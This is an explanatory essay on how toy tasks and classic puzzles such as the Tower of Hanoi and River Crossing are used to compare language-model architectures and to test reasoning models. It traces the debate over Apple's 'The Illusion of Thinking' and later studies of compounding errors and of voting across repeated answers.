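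Some recent commercial designs did go through toy tests. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Three of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which combines the delta rule with a separate rate of forgetting for each part of its memory. The fourth uses full attention.

*Kimi Linear* first compares KDA with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 in two-layer networks on three toy tasks: reversing a random sequence, multi-query recall, and keeping track of 64 stacks of items. KDA had the highest accuracy at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba2 failed all three tasks. The paper presents these results as confirmation that KDA's finer control over forgetting helps.

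The team settled other choices on real data. It compared ratios of KDA to full attention in 16-layer language models, and three to one gave the lowest validation perplexity, 5.65, against 5.77 for full attention alone. Removing the short convolution raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, a small effect but an independent sign that mixing neighbouring tokens helps on real text.

Then came a larger test. The team trained three versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens:

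| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid with KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

KDA beat Gated DeltaNet on long texts, as it had on the toy tasks. *Kimi Linear* also reports that, in separate runs at smaller sizes, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the KDA hybrid to reach the same loss. In 2026 Kimi used KDA in 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, which the company describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

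The toy tests were less reliable for Mamba2. It failed multi-query recall in Moonshot's tests, but Allen-Zhu found that even one layer of it does well on one-hop look-ups, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Failing such a test also didn't rule out practical use, because a toy test of a single kind of layer can't predict how well a hybrid will do. Falcon-H1, a family of language models from 2025, combines Mamba2 with full attention, which can take over the look-ups.

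Another Chinese company, MiniMax, made the opposite decision at about the same time. Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that the company's small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual leaderboards, but larger ones had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning. The team devised new proxy tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but didn't know whether those tests would still predict performance at an even larger scale. It used full attention for M2.

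The leaderboards contained exam questions and mathematics problems rather than toy tasks, so small-scale tests on realistic material can mislead designers too. MiniMax found the same weakness that Depo exposes in fixed-memory designs. The match is suggestive, but the Depo results didn't predict it, because MiniMax's models were hybrids, which Allen-Zhu had left out of the comparison and expected to do better.

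MiniMax also tested a form of attention that needs less computation because some layers look only at a window of recent tokens. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, reports that this version and full attention both scored 99 on two RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens. With 128,000 tokens, on a task of finding the most common words, full attention scored 90 and the windowed version 72. RULER's tasks are synthetic, so the difference did appear on a toy task once researchers tested a large model at a realistic length. MiniMax has since turned to another form of sparse attention for its M3 model, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

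### Predicting before the large run

It is circular to tune an architecture to a task and then cite its score on that task as evidence that the architecture is good. H3's perfect recall was weak evidence because its designers had chosen its parts to achieve it. Allen-Zhu found another example. Other researchers had proposed a way of setting Mamba2's starting weights to improve recall and performance on longer inputs, but on the five deeper tasks it brought no measurable benefit and often made results worse.

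Designers of an architecture can also write their own test. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a version of recall in which the same key has different values in different contexts, so the network has to keep several memories and choose between them. This task suits the paper's own design, which is meant to switch between memories. The paper also reports that nearly all the rival recurrent designs solved the task once their memories were large enough.

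Each team chooses its own tasks and settings, which can favour its design even if nobody intends that. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) note in *Tasklets* that this also makes results hard to compare across studies. Prechelt made a similar complaint about training methods in the 1990s. *Tasklets* offers a shared set of small tasks with a common procedure, which limits how far a team can adjust the test to suit its design.

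A shared test still has to predict how designs will perform at scale. The most convincing evidence would be a ranking of several designs, with the expected size of the differences, published before anyone trains them at scale. MAD's correlation shows that such rankings can be informative, and Moonshot's results agree with one. But Moonshot published its toy scores and its large runs together, so readers can't tell whether it would have reported toy scores that disagreed with the large runs. A proper test would also require training some of the designs rejected because of their toy scores, and designers use toy tasks to avoid that expense.

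## Puzzles as tests of reasoning models

Researchers use toy recall tasks to choose between architectures, and they use old puzzles to test very large language models that are already trained. In June 2025, a team at Apple gave such puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles were hard enough, and suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics soon found faults in the test, and the argument led to better experiments on why such models fail.

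### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to mathematics benchmarks partly because they could make a puzzle harder one disk or one checker at a time without changing its rules. A simulator could also check every move, including moves in the model's written reasoning. They also suspected that benchmark answers had leaked into training data. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, than on the 2024 edition, but the models did worse, as one would expect if their training data had included the 2024 questions.

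| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
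| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with closely related models that answer without long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle.

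On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored almost zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the difficulty where their accuracy collapsed, they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left.

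Difficulty depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. It typically made its first illegal move there around move four. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because those examples are rare on the web.

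In another experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. Accuracy on Hanoi and Checkers Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so they concluded that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps. But while the Hanoi algorithm determines every move, the Checkers Jumping algorithm only tells the model to try possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still has to do nearly all of the searching. The Checkers Jumping result is therefore weak evidence about how well the models follow instructions.

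### One slip in a thousand moves

To move n disks in Hanoi, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023.

Suppose a model uses this method but gets each move right only 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. Its chance of a flawless run with ten disks is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table gives the chance for other sizes and accuracies.

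| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

On the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes one error per thousand moves on average has about six chances in a quadrillion of finishing without an error. It will score zero, as will a model that has no idea how to solve the puzzle. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask for the method itself or for one move at a time. Apple's experiment also offers some evidence, because giving the models the Hanoi algorithm made little difference, which is what we would expect if they already knew the method but made mistakes in carrying it out.

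### Impossible crossings and shortened answers

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but Apple's team had tested the models on six or more pairs with such a boat and counted every failure against them.

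Lawsen also argued that the models had cut long answers short. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens. The solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple's team allowed. Lawsen acknowledged that most models had failed well before this limit, but cited an output in which a model described the pattern and then stopped to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

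In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They described the larger crossings as having different dynamics, though those puzzles can't be solved. They also noted that most models had already failed with three pairs. Their argument about output limits was stronger than their critics'. A model that merely stops early doesn't make an illegal move, but the models typically made their first one around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

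They rejected the test that asked models for programs because the standard solutions are probably in the training data. They compared it to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, which would defeat the purpose of the exam. They also asked how anyone could expect a model that can't reliably carry out steps to write complex code. This is a fair point about reliability, but Lawsen's trials are still relevant to the cause of the failure, because they suggest that the models had the method available. They don't suggest that the models could have worked it out for themselves.

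According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said the comment was a joke that people had mistaken for a serious rebuttal. It contained many mistakes but was right about the impossible crossings.

Others thought Apple's results confirmed older doubts. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that even reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data. The best support for this view was that the models did worse on River Crossing than on Hanoi, a longer but more familiar puzzle.

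Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. They used only solvable crossings and found that the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This setting is easy despite its size because a simple routine works: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and that pair crosses again with the next. If everyone travels in pairs, no actor is ever without an agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The hardest settings were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine is available, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

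Correcting the test reversed the result for River Crossing but not for Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few moves at a time, so output limits no longer mattered, but it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Errors that build up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number, and is then given words from the list whose numbers it must add to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

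If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

By this calculation, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that the model completes runs ten times as long.

In their experiments, however, accuracy per step fell as runs got longer. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors in later turns, and so did larger models. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not. Written reasoning also allowed much longer runs. In a single answer, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six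 when they answered directly. Sinha and colleagues warned that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Independent errors don't explain Apple's Hanoi results well either. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time should, on that assumption, solve eight disks 66% of the time, but the reasoning models had mostly collapsed by then. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long task and cause a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has one setting for the amount of noise, r, and another for the number of directions in which errors can build up. With two directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

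1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

The table compares the two assumptions, with both set to give 95% for five disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

The last column is an illustration, not a fit to Apple's data, but it looks much more like the collapse Apple's team reported. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three models and eight kinds of task, using about 200,000 prompts. It matched the observed accuracy well in most cases and failed completely in one. A curve with two adjustable settings can fit the data for more than one reason, so the match doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

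Their account weakens one of Apple's replies. Shojaee and colleagues had argued that choosing tokens at random did not cause the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when it always picked the most probable token. But inaccuracies inside the network would remain even without random choice.

### A million moves by voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. A program repeated the call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since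 these were more often wrong.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million moves without an error. Voting on each move and accepting one only when it leads by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

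With separate calls, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This is strong evidence that much of the difficulty of a large Hanoi puzzle comes from keeping up a long run of moves rather than from any single move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues may have had less success with short stages because they reused Apple's standard prompt with small changes, and that prompt gave no strategy. The million-move run doesn't show that a language model can plan, because people supplied the strategy and divided up the work, and a program passed the position from one call to the next. However, the strategy was the one that models most often suggested when asked.

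### The same puzzles in 2026

Voting among a model's repeated answers fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, using models that included GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at a low reasoning setting. The models were given a rule for choosing each move. In Hanoi, o4-mini rarely made errors at any step, but in Checkers Jumping it got a few steps wrong more than half the time, so voting chose the wrong answer at those steps.

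Most of o4-mini's Checkers errors occurred when it updated the board after choosing a move. It tended to drop one R from a long row of Rs, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help. With voting on single moves, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, which is hard to explain by a general limit on complexity. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict several moves ahead from overlapping starting points. This way, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves each.

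*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, among them Hanoi, Checkers Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy again dropped sharply beyond some level of difficulty. At the fourth level of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided this drop, so newer models still failed, but not all at the same level of difficulty.

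Utsho and colleagues' formula for success, the accuracy per step raised to the number of steps, predicts a sudden collapse for any model that makes occasional errors, even if it follows the right algorithm throughout. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success in the Tower of Hanoi falls from 77% at eight disks to 1.7% at twelve. Yet they expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, and took sudden collapse as a sign of brittle rules of thumb.

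Small networks trained on these puzzles are no better a guide to large ones. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), small models learned only Blocks World to any great extent. They scored 0% on River Crossing, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve with 100 pairs.

### From a failure to a ceiling

Apple's results show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle when it had to write out every move without tools. They don't establish a general limit on reasoning, which would have to hold across other models, other prompts and other ways of dividing up the work, where later experiments found exceptions. The pessimists of the 1980s had made a similar leap from parity to a general limit. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning.

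Results showing that models fail at a puzzle can also go out of date within months. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro failed every puzzle in sets of 200 very hard Sudokus, 200 Snowflake puzzles (a Sudoku variant) and 200 hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute, though the Sudokus were much harder for them. The Snowflake puzzles in the two tests came from different versions of the generator, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But the April Snowflake set included puzzles with extra clues filled in, so it was not obviously harder.
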